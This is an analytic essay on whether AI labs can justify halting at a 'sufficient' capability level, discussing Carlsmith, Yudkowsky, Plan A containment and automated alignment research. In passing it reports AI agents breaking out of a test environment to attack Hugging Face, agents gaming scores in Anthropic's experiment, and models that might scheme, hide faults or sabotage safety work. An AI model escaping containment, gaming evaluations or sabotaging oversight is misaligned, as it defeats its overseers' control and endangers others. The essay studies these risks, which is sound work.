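# Capability sufficiency arguments: can an AI lab justify stopping at "enough"?

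## What the argument claims and what "enough" could mean

A capability sufficiency argument is one kind of reason for an AI company to stop making its systems stronger. The claim is that AI of some given level, under human control, is enough to secure the goals that matter, so the company need not build anything beyond it. Suppose a company's newest model matches the best human researchers. The model runs in guarded data centres, people and other AI systems monitor it, and repeated tests suggest that it could not escape if it tried. The company has the chips and know-how to train a successor, but someone on the staff proposes not to, arguing that the current model can do the work they wanted AI for. Whether that is a good reason depends on what the work was, who else is training successors, and a few assumptions that are easy to leave unstated.

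Such a company is a *frontier lab*, one that trains the most capable AI models of its time. *Scaling* means making AI more capable by any route, including more computation, better algorithms, more training, and research that AI itself carries out. A lab that bought no more chips but used its models to improve their own training methods would therefore not have stopped scaling. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes automated AI research as "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". Researchers call it *recursive self-improvement* when AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors.

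*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. *Control* means keeping a system from doing serious harm even if it is not aligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines control more broadly in its glossary, as the ability to influence a system's behaviour, including by halting it. The company in the example relies on control in the narrower sense. Its model is guarded, but may or may not be trustworthy.

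Real labs in December 2026 are still some way short of that example, but closer than they were a year ago. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of their own.

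### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Goal: some goal, or set of goals, is important enough to settle whether the lab should go on scaling.
2. Level: AI of capability level L is enough to secure that goal.
3. Safe use: people can use AI of level L without unacceptable risk, for as long as the work takes.
4. Conversion: the lab, or the world, will actually turn that capability into the result, and in time.
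5. Durability: the result will last while others continue to scale.
6. Therefore the lab need not build anything above L.

The premise about level sets a lower bound on L, and the premise about safe use sets an upper bound. The lower bound is the *minimum sufficient level*, m, the lowest level at which people can secure the goal. The upper bound is the *maximum safe level*, s, the highest level that people can use without unacceptable risk, given the safeguards of the time. The argument needs m ≤ L ≤ s, but nothing guarantees that m ≤ s.

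The premise that people most often skip is conversion, the step from having a model that could do the work to getting the work done. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on using AI labour to make AI safer, distinguishes drawing out a model's useful abilities from devoting enough of its labour to safety, and thinks both may be hard. Conversion also takes time, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if competition doubles the pace of development, each generation of AI has half as long to contribute to safety research before a stronger one replaces it.

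The goal premise needs some assurance that the lab's list of goals is complete, because a lab with enough capability for every goal on its list may still have reason to continue if it left something important off. The conclusion that a lab need not build is also weaker than the conclusion that it should not. To reach the stronger conclusion, a defender has to add that the next step up has some drawback or danger. Most people in the debate would grant that much, and if the goals are already secure, even a small danger may be enough reason to stop.

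### Other reasons to stop, and other ways of slowing down

People also oppose further scaling because they think the next system would be too dangerous or not worth the money. Both reasons are easy to confuse with sufficiency.

The argument from danger would hold even if present models were useless. Pachocki makes this argument when he writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He does not claim that present models are enough, and elsewhere in the essay he gives a reason to think they are not.

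The argument from cost concerns whether further scaling is worth the money. Raffel's *When will language models be good enough?* suggests that smaller open models may already be good enough for some tasks, and cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computation required for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. Econlib's *Learning the bitter lesson in 2026* adds that scaling does not cure unpredictable errors, which may cancel part of the economic gain from scaling.

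These positions can be distinguished by what evidence would change someone's mind. Convincing proof that the successor is safe would defeat the argument from danger, and evidence that it would be hugely profitable would defeat the argument from cost. Someone who thinks the present level is enough could accept both and still see no need to build, though proof of safety would remove much of the motive for refusing. That person should reconsider if they learn that the goal can't be reached at the present level, or that it won't stay secured.

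The argument supports a *stop*, which means not scaling past a chosen level and setting no date to resume. If developers agree on such a level, or a law imposes one, it is a *capability ceiling*. A *pause* is temporary from the outset. For example, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, includes a mandatory pause on improving frontier models as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

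*Pacing* slows the growth of capability without halting it, and most of their paper is about ways to do that. A government could require labs to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving outside users and 25 percent on openly published safety work. It could bar labs from using a model for AI research until about nine months after the model finished training. Or it could cap the existential risk each company creates, for example at 1 percent a month.

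Withholding a release is also different from stopping at "enough". A lab that trains a stronger model and keeps it in-house has still scaled, and may be using that model to build the next one. Lifland and colleagues therefore extend their pause to internal models. Pachocki's statement that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" is about training, not release, but "as needed" makes it a promise to pause rather than a claim to have enough.

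Stopping does not eliminate danger either. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan separates *step hazard*, the danger of advancing to a stronger model, from *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world at all. Stopping removes the step hazard, but the state hazard keeps accumulating. If the state hazard is 1 percent a month, it adds up to H = 0.12 over twelve months, and the formula 1 − e^(−H) gives roughly a one-in-nine chance of catastrophe within the year. Over ten years, the same formula gives about 70 percent. Safety research can lower the monthly hazard, as it does in Gan's model. But a capability level that looks acceptably safe for one year of use may not be safe for ten, so the safe-use premise has to include how long the work takes.

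### Enough for what, and against whom

For some goals, whether a capability level is enough depends on other people's AI. If r is the highest level anyone else has, sufficiency is *absolute* when the minimum sufficient level m stays the same as r rises, and *relative* when m rises with r.

Suppose the company in the example uses its model to design a drug for tuberculosis and to find and close every security hole it can in a hospital's computer network. A rival later trains a stronger model. The drug still works as well as before, but the network may no longer be secure, because the rival's model can find holes that the first one missed. The level of capability that was enough for the drug is no longer enough for the defence, even though the company's model hasn't changed.

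Material benefits such as cures and cheap goods mostly behave like the drug. Each has its own threshold, and some may need less capability than one would expect. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, holds that people might get the benefits of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) without building superintelligent agents, or might give up some of the benefits for safety. But wealth also brings power. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), imagines that AI lets the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by only 100 percent. After ten years the ratio between them has grown about ninefold, and the larger country could crush its rival. So even if a level of capability is enough for prosperity in absolute terms, whether it is enough for a government that measures itself against a rival can depend on the rival's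 level.

Defence against misuse is the clearest case in which "enough" is relative. Pachocki calls the need for defensive systems against other AI the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. The threshold is whatever capability it takes to stop current attackers, whether they are people with AI tools or AI agents pursuing their own aims. It might not have to rise forever. Carlsmith notes that AI could transform baseline security if it could formally verify (mathematically prove) that enough of the world's code is secure. To the extent that such proofs cover the ways an attacker could get in, a stronger attacker gains little, and the threshold starts to look absolute. Defence against an engineered pathogen has no obvious equivalent to such proofs.

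Alignment research has a more definite threshold, which Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sets at or above the level of top human experts. The sufficiency is absolute in one sense, because knowledge does not become obsolete when a rival trains a better model, but researchers must have the knowledge before somebody builds the system that requires it. The goal is also odd for a sufficiency argument, because the usual purpose of alignment research is to make stronger AI safe to build. A lab that says its model is "enough for alignment research" may mean that it can stop for good, but more often it means that it can stop for now.

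AI could also help produce evidence that persuades governments. Carlsmith's suggestions include forecasting, automated testing, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. The threshold for "enough" here depends as much on the audience as on the technology, and it may be low. Kahn recounts that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. An incident like that provides evidence without requiring a stronger model. Sufficiency here is close to absolute, because a sound demonstration of danger stays sound whatever a rival has built. A government might still reply that the next model won't pose the same danger.

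Enforcing a halt involves both checking that others comply and compelling those who refuse. Compliance could be checked with monitoring devices on chips, for example, or inspections that protect trade secrets. Carlsmith thinks helping with coordination may require less capable AI than alignment research does, and Alexander reports that the technology for monitoring data centres could be ready within one or two years. For compulsion, Carlsmith's list extends to cyber operations that shut down dangerous projects and, in the extreme case, military force. How capable an AI must be to compel a halt depends on the strength of the target, since AI that can disable a weaker project's data centre may fail against a stronger project.

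The most ambitious goal is to end what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, calls the acute risk period, the years in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that equals humans at almost all cognitive tasks) could cause an existential catastrophe. MIRI (2017) expected a careful project to use AI on "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks" that would be sufficient to end the period. Some writers call a single action that achieves this a *pivotal act*. The threshold is the capability those tasks require, which nobody has specified. Sufficiency is relative at first, because MIRI's account requires the project to have a technological lead large enough to leave time for safety work. If the tasks succeed, it becomes absolute, because nobody else can undo the result. Carlsmith doubts that the focus should be on one dramatic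 act. Many small improvements by many people could add up to the same effect, in which case there may be no single capability level at which ending the period becomes possible.

Talk of "levels" is a simplification that fits current systems poorly. Pachocki points out that AI can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. He describes current models as becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. Yet OpenAI's figures, in Kahn's report, show that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks on which agents worked for four to eight hours, and that researchers hand over very little high-level planning. A model could plausibly be above the maximum safe level in hacking while still below the minimum sufficient level in research.

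### From task AI to Plan A

The idea that an AI should be only as strong as its job requires is about a decade old. It grew out of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between a "genie", an AI that carries out orders, and a "sovereign", an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own. By March 2016 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was collecting research problems about genies, which he called "task-based AGI", in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*. According to *Task-directed AGI*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, one attraction of this kind of AI was that a task is finite. A sovereign would presumably keep improving itself indefinitely, whereas the makers of a task AI could in principle limit its power to what its tasks required.

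Yudkowsky warned early on, in *Limited AGI*, that limits are harder to impose than they look, because more power is useful for almost any task and an AI can often derive a particular skill from more general ones. In the discussion attached to the Arbital page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised an early form of the durability problem when he objected that an AI which consults people on every medium- or long-term decision would be at an enormous disadvantage, for little gain in safety.

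In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *Minimality principle* that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents the AGIs built soon afterwards from destroying the world. He judged a plan's danger by the thinking it demands of the AI, not by how risky the plan looks from outside. Two months later, MIRI's strategy statement recommended systems with "the bare minimum of capabilities" needed to end the acute risk period.

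OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) set out a plan to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, using 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured to that date. The plan treated human level as enough for one goal, which was to go beyond human level. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said in episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023) that they would ask the automated researcher to work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI's current plan is similar. Pachocki wants to build an automated AI researcher and then work through the alignment problem with it.

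The idea of holding AI at one level for a long time became prominent in 2025 and 2026. Carlsmith proposed that developers concentrate their restraint on a "sweet spot", where AI is strong enough to transform safety work but not yet able to overpower humanity. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, imagines an international deal that includes a long but temporary halt at about the level of top human geniuses. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project thinks people can delay superintelligence but cannot prevent it. The project relies on a treaty between governments because it does not expect a lab that wins the race to slow down on its own.

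Plan A depends on low capability, which in 2017 was an extra safety margin. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, written to correct misreadings of MIRI's statement, insisted that developers should keep capabilities minimal in addition to making alignment their top priority, and that a good plan should fail safely if the system turned out much smarter than they intended. When a commenter asked about running an imperfectly aligned system at a scale small enough for it to behave, the reply was that anyone who has to rely heavily on this is "probably in a really bad state". Plan A relies on it quite heavily. In Alexander's account, the safety of its genius-level systems depends mainly on keeping them where they cannot escape, which works only because they are not even smarter.

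## Whether any level is both useful enough and safe enough

Plan A can work only if AI can be strong enough to do the work and still weak enough to guard. Every capability sufficiency argument depends on some version of this condition, which means that the minimum sufficient level m must not exceed the maximum safe level s. If a goal takes AI at level 60 on some imaginary scale, and people can only handle AI up to level 50, any system the lab can safely use will be too weak for the job.

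Neither number is fixed, though. Better safeguards raise s, because tighter monitoring and more secure data centres let people use a system that would otherwise be too dangerous. Progress on alignment also raises s, since a system that doesn't try to cause harm needs less guarding. Better use of existing systems lowers m. A lab that learns to get more out of a model, gives it better tools or runs a million copies of it may achieve a result at level 50 that it had expected only at level 60. Tom Reed reports one interviewee's view that there is a large "product overhang", meaning that society could spend years learning to use today's models better even if nobody trained new ones.

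The two kinds of improvement can conflict. More copies, tools and access make a model more useful, but they also give it more ways to do harm and its overseers more to monitor. A lab could therefore lower both m and s and end up no better off.

Even if m is below s, the band between them has to be wide enough for a model to land in it. If the band runs from 60 to 65 and each new model scores ten points higher than the last, a lab could go from 58 to 68 and skip it. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten (2026), Scott Alexander estimates how long it might take to get from AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields. He gives a 25 percent chance that this takes less than a year, a 50 percent chance that it takes less than four, and a 75 percent chance that it takes less than ten. Those endpoints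 aren't m and s, but most proposals for stopping at "enough" aim somewhere between them. If that progress takes less than a year, a lab would have months to notice where it was and stop.

### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is the band between m and s when the goal is to make civilisation better at handling AI. He divides that goal into three "security factors", each of which is an ability. *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, *risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be, and *capability restraint* is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it.

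An AI is in the sweet spot if it meets two conditions. It must be capable enough to radically improve the security factors if people can get it to do the work. It must also have no way of disempowering humanity that has a non-trivial chance of succeeding against people's countermeasures. The second condition depends on what the AI could do, so it can hold even if nobody knows the AI's goals.

This band matters because of two feedback loops. One is recursive self-improvement. In the other, AI that people can use safely speeds up safety work, which lets them safely use somewhat better AI. If only the first loop benefits from AI labour, capability soon exceeds s. Carlsmith therefore describes a strategy of reaching the sweet spot, staying there as long as possible, and putting a great deal of AI labour into the security factors. He notes, however, that holding capability fixed also limits the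 quality of the AI labour available for safety.

If the world will tolerate only two years of restraint in total, pausing in the sweet spot makes better use of them than pausing earlier, because very capable AI could do safety work throughout. During an earlier pause, humans would do most of that work. Pausing after the sweet spot would mean working with systems that could overpower humanity if they chose to.

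Carlsmith isn't sure that restraint is limited in this way. An early pause might make a later one easier, because labs and governments would have practised coordinating and built some of the institutions they need. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of a plan to race towards danger and stop at the last moment. The same worry applies to sufficiency arguments generally, because they give a lab a reason to keep going until it reaches the chosen level.

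He also doesn't claim that there is a level of capability that is both useful enough and safe enough. By the time AI can greatly improve safety, it may also be able to overpower humanity, and he grants in a footnote that the dangerous level might even come first. The range of suitable levels may also be so narrow that labs pass through it before they can use it. Even if labs stay within it, they may fail to get good safety work out of their systems, because they can't judge the work well enough or because the systems sabotage it.

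The capability level that is both useful enough and safe enough might also differ between security factors. If coordination does need less capable AI than alignment research, a government could use weaker AI to gain time for work that needs stronger AI, and the argument wouldn't depend on a single threshold.

Carlsmith calls the range above the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people are relying on it not to. Useful safety work can continue there, but only if alignment is good enough to make up for what control no longer provides. Within this zone, the danger is greater if the AI has many easy routes to power than if it has one difficult one, and greater if a few systems could succeed than if millions would have to cooperate.

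### When capability is more than one number

The discussion so far treats capability as a single quantity. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay called that an obvious oversimplification, though reasonable for a toy model, and was more doubtful about the idea of a maximum safe level. The level a company could use safely if it did everything right may be well above what it can use safely given the coordination problems real companies have. The maximum safe level also differs between companies. If every lab will soon have AI at level L, it isn't very reassuring that the most careful lab can use it safely. Carlsmith replied that he had tried more complicated versions and decided to trade some accuracy for simplicity.

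When many skills matter, there must be an attainable combination of skill levels that is strong enough in everything the goal requires and, given the safeguards, weak enough in everything that makes a system dangerous. Suppose a goal needs research ability of 60, and any hacking ability above 50 defeats the safeguards. A model with 60 in research and 40 in hacking would meet both requirements. If a model instead has 45 in research and 70 in hacking, it is already too dangerous but not yet useful enough, and general training would probably raise both numbers.

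The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face look more like the second model. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, adds that the agents used previously unknown software flaws and were trying to find an answer key. At about that time, OpenAI's agents still needed human help on most of the longer research tasks they completed. This shows that agents can gain a dangerous skill before a useful one. It doesn't prove that the condition fails, because better containment can raise the amount of hacking ability that is safe.

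Carlsmith has a related worry about "uneven capability arrival", in which the skills needed to automate AI research come much earlier than those needed for safety work. If that happened, a lab could use its model to build a more capable successor but not to make the successor safe, so it would gain less by stopping there than the single scale suggests.

Yudkowsky doubts that developers can avoid the problem by training only the skills they want. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, he argues that good methods for solving wanted problems readily carry over to unwanted ones, so nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Security work is a real example, because a model that can find vulnerabilities to fix can also find vulnerabilities to exploit.

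Some skills may be easier to hold back. Kokotajlo suggests the United States and China could agree not to train AI to be very good at persuasion. In Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, developers would measure how good their systems are at hacking and at manipulating people, and make sure the data centres could withstand both. A capability ceiling might therefore have to include separate limits on particular skills as well as a limit on the overall level.

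### The search for a weak pivotal act

For some goals, no level of capability may be both useful enough and safe enough. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argues that this is true of the goal that matters most to him, which is stopping other people from building a dangerous AI.

Yudkowsky supposes that, because chips are widespread and algorithms keep improving, five other projects will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading project can. If the leader stops at a weak, safe system, which he compares to a sponge, it does nothing to prevent this. He concludes that the leader has to carry out a "pivotal act" that stops the others. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips that labs use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power the actual act would take.

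Yudkowsky then considers what AI could do the job. An AI that could destroy the world's chips could also kill everyone, so people would need to align it first. An AI that posts well-informed arguments on social media is harmless, but it won't stop another lab. He sees no reason to expect that an AI in between would be both useful enough and safe enough. If people can't solve the problem now, he says, they need a system that can think of things they can't, and such a system isn't safe merely because it is weak.

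Training makes this harder. A developer can't let an AI fail a million times at building nanotechnology, and can't rehearse a worldwide operation against rivals. The system would have to apply what it learned in safe conditions to a very different and dangerous task, and its alignment would have to carry over too. Yudkowsky adds that many alignment problems won't appear at safe levels of capability. For example, developers have little chance to learn how to handle a system that can deceive them while their systems still can't.

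One argument that no level is both useful enough and safe enough is that people in the field looked for a weak pivotal act and nobody named one. This is some evidence, but its strength depends on how many kinds of act they considered. The other argument is that a task people can't do today must need thinking they can't do themselves. This doesn't follow, because people may be unable to do a task because they disagree about it or because there aren't enough of them. For example, rewriting most of the world's insecure software might need a hundred million expert programmers but no superhuman insight, and human-level AI could supply the programmers.

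Yudkowsky's standard of safety is also stricter than a sufficiency argument needs. His "passively safe" AI is weak enough to be harmless even without safeguards. The maximum safe level s is set with safeguards in place, so it can be higher. Even if every pivotal act requires AI above the passively safe level, people might still be able to perform one with AI that safeguards keep safe.

Yudkowsky would expect the guards to fail. He thinks an AI substantially smarter than people would be dangerous even if it could only produce output for them to read. But this doesn't settle whether AI only about as smart as the best people would be dangerous, and Plan A sets its ceiling at that level.

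In a 2022 reply that Carlsmith quotes, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that "no particular act needs to be pivotal" for the risk to fall greatly. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent a year and ten separate improvements each remove a fifth of the remaining risk, the annual risk falls to just over 1 percent. Each improvement has its own minimum sufficient level, and all of these could be lower than the level needed to destroy every chip. Carlsmith's candidates for such improvements include rapid diagnostics for new diseases, tools that block AI manipulation and systems that watch for AI acting on its own.

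The calculation assumes that each improvement reduces all of the risk. Suppose instead that 2 of the 10 percentage points come from one reckless developer whom none of the improvements affects. The total then falls only to just under 3 percent, most of it from that developer. Yudkowsky's objection therefore still stands despite Christiano's reply. Small improvements can add up, but some of them have to affect the people least willing to cooperate, and those may take more power than the others.

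Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, accepts that there are no weak pivotal acts, but concludes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that no institution should try to change the world's course alone. A lab that intended to burn everyone's chips would frighten its rivals into trying to act first. It would also have to hire people willing to break property laws and cross borders, and its own executives might reasonably fear them. Critch would prefer that several states and companies each carry out part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. He thinks this approach is safer and more practical, but doesn't predict that it will succeed.

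Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter added that software able to recognise rogue AI would have to be complicated and often updated, so a superhuman hacker could probably break it.

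These are good objections to the example, which seems about as coercive as a single pivotal act. Critch's general point is stronger, because cooperation changes how much the AI has to do. The threshold in *AGI Ruin* is so high because one project acts against everyone else. If governments order their own companies to stop, most of the power comes from law and police, and AI can help with smaller tasks such as monitoring. But governments could give those orders today, which is a problem for a sufficiency argument. If they lack the will, waiting for a more capable AI needs another justification, such as the evidence it might provide or the alignment research it might do.

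### Why Plan A stops at top-human level

Plan A is close to the kind of process Critch wanted, with governments enforcing it. The AI Futures Project sets it out in the scenario *AI 2040* (2026), in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. They then raise a shared limit on AI capability until the mid-2030s, when they stop at about the level of top human geniuses. Companies can keep making more copies of their systems but can't make smarter ones.

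The scenario sets the ceiling this high because its authors don't trust the deal to last. Alexander explains that if the two countries merely wait, the agreement will probably collapse and leave them where they started, so they need to solve alignment within a decade or two. Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors, doubts that human researchers could do that in a decade on their own. He finds it plausible that a billion honest, human-level AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, could do it in a few years.

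The level is no higher because the authors want people to be able to tell whether the AI is behaving well. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that at human level the checking ultimately rests on human judgement, since an expert can look at a task and say what the right behaviour would have been. Alexander adds that such systems would be similar enough to current ones that today's imperfect alignment methods would still more or less work.

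But the plan doesn't rely on those methods at first. Kokotajlo expects developers to find that their systems are misaligned, with vices such as occasional dishonesty, though not perfectly evil. A smart system might also hide its faults for as long as that was useful, so good behaviour would be weak evidence of good intentions. The plan therefore starts with containment. The systems run in guarded data centres, AI from other companies monitors them, people review anything suspicious, and testers keep trying to defeat the defences.

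Containment gives researchers time for what Kokotajlo calls ordinary science: changing how they train a system, observing the effects and studying its internals. He hopes that a couple of years of this, with huge investment, would produce AI that is "non-robustly virtuous". Such a system would be honest as far as anyone could tell, and researchers would understand fairly well how it became honest, but nobody could prove that it would stay honest in untested situations. These systems would then look for alignment methods with firmer guarantees. If they found none, the halt could continue.

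The authors don't think containment would work for superintelligence, because once a system's plans go beyond what any expert can evaluate, experts can no longer say what correct behaviour looks like. Testing has a similar limit, since people and genius-level AI can find out what a genius-level system might try, but can't count on thinking of everything a much smarter one would. Carlsmith also points out that containing superhuman strategies requires superhuman oversight, although he doesn't think it's totally obvious that containment alone must fail.

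Meanwhile, the need for containment may grow. Alexander thinks smarter systems could be less well aligned because they would act more independently, scheme more coherently and have more options unlike anything in their training. So for an AI whose alignment nobody can verify, s probably lies somewhere between top-human level and superintelligence, and the chosen ceiling is near the bottom of that range.

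The large number of systems that makes top-human AI sufficient for the task also makes it harder to keep safe. A billion AIs thinking at 100 times human speed would do as much thinking as 100 billion people, more than ten times the world's population. Humans could check only a tiny part of it, so AI would have to do nearly all the monitoring. Even if each system is no smarter than a top human expert, a billion of them working together might produce designs that no expert could assess.

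The containment has to be ready in time, too. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will outperform any human expert before 2029 at more than 50 percent, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20 percent. On Kokotajlo's estimate, AI would more likely than not pass the proposed ceiling before the year when governments agree on one in the scenario.

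Researchers at MIRI doubt that the plan would get as far as honest genius-level AI. Kokotajlo says they expect the people in charge to approve, at some point, systems that only seem aligned. MIRI's Nate Soares, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), expects humans and AI working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be to back off from superintelligence, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He still calls the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, and thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI development down.

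Kokotajlo, who helped write Plan A, puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if the world adopts it, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. That estimate covers the whole plan, including what happens after the halt, so the risk at the ceiling itself should be lower. He accepts the odds because he thinks humans would more likely than not lose control if the race continued. Whether top-human AI is below the maximum safe level therefore depends on what "unacceptable risk" means. Someone who believes the alternative is a race may accept a risk that someone who believes the world could stop now would not.

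The longer a halt lasts, the lower the monthly risk must be to keep the total risk the same. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on safety research. A total risk of 15 percent over a ten-year halt would average only about 0.14 percent a month. To keep the ten-year total to 5 percent, the containment would have to hold the monthly risk to about 0.04 percent.

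The main alternative that the AI Futures Project takes seriously is to stop much sooner, which it calls Plan S, for "shut it down". In the online discussion of the scenario, one of the project's writers conceded that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". It avoids having to guard a billion geniuses, but it also gives up their help. If the agreement broke down after ten years, the alignment problem might be little closer to a solution than when the agreement began.

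## Whether capped systems could do the alignment research

The main loss under Plan S would be AI labour for alignment research, which is the purpose people most often give for a capped system. Kokotajlo's billion honest researchers are the most ambitious version of the idea, but a single lab could try it on a smaller scale.

The lab stops at a level where its model can do research and its safeguards can still contain the model. It tests whether the model is *scheming*, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Then it sets many copies of the model to work on alignment. At first the copies write code and run experiments, while people choose the questions and interpret the results. As people check the work and come to trust it, the copies take on more of the research. The last stage is *handover*, when humans let AI systems take over safety research or other decisions without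 checking each step.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of automated alignment research that repeats with each generation of AI. The current agents study how to align their successor and help estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the lab deploys the successor and gives it the same job. A lab under a cap would do only the first round. It would keep the same agents at work until it had a convincing case for building the next level, and if it never had one, it wouldn't build that level.

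### Fitting decades of research into three months

A lab acting alone has limited time because its rivals are still training. Suppose it leads the nearest rival by three months, and the research it needs would take humans 25 years, or 300 months. The work then has to go 100 times faster than humans would do it. If the research would take humans 125 years, it has to go 500 times faster. These workloads are guesses that nobody has derived from a list of open problems. If the required speedup is closer to ten times, the plan is much easier.

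Testing also uses up the lead. If the lab spends one of its three months checking for scheming, the required speed-up rises to 150 to 750 times. Training a stronger model before stopping takes time too. In the worst case, the lab stops late and finds its model too slow for the time left, so it scales again and loses more of its lead.

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 Redwood Research essay, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that AI no smarter than top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. A more optimistic figure is 50. Going from 1,000 human researchers to 100,000 AI ones might make the work another 10 to 20 times faster, and working around the clock might triple the speed again. Using the figure of 50, these estimates multiply to a speedup of 1,500 to 3,000 times.

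That estimate already allows for crowding, since a hundred times as many workers give only 10 to 20 times the speed. But some work, such as a training run, doesn't go faster with quicker thinking or more workers. In three months, a team can do about 4,300 half-hour experiments one after another, but only about 90 that take a day each, or 13 that take a week. With enough chips it can run many at once, though this doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Theoretical work needs less computation and could speed up more.

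Human checking may be the slowest part of AI-run alignment research. If people have to read the AI's papers, learn its techniques and develop intuitions about them, checking could take nearly as long as doing the research. Methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides for a human judge, might make supervised research ten times faster, though a hundred times seems unlikely.

A small amount of slow work is enough to spoil the total. If a share *f* of the research goes at human speed and AI makes the rest *a* times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*a*). With *a* = 1,000, the formula gives:

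| Share at human speed | Overall speed-up | Human-equivalent research in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 2.5 years |
| 2% | 48 times | 12 years |
| 1% | 91 times | 23 years |
| 0.2% | 334 times | 83 years |

One percent of 25 years is three months, so even on the smaller workload, a lab that does 1 percent of the research at human speed uses up its whole lead on that part.

Lengthening the stop makes much more difference than speeding up the AI. With ten years instead of three months, the same workloads need a speed-up of only 2.5 to 12.5 times, and supervised research at ten times human speed would complete a century of human work. This is a reason to prefer a treaty like Plan A's to relying on one lab's head start.

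### What AI agents have done so far

No experiment has come close to testing a hundredfold speed-up. But in two Anthropic projects in 2026, AI agents did pieces of alignment research largely on their own.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the first, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on training a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model is no better than the weak one after training, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days improving the most promising existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

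The agents developed their methods on chat tasks, the same ones the researchers had used to develop the 0.23 baseline, and the methods worked less well elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. When the researchers tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, they found no statistically significant improvement. This isn't conclusive, because they tried only one idea and scored it in a simple way. But they also noticed that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given.

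Some agents cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Another was supposed to have the model predict whether code worked, but ran the code instead. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. It had deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems don't have.

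*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers a wider range of problems, with ten known failures that include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour and got a score. The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The share was lowest for sycophancy and highest for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

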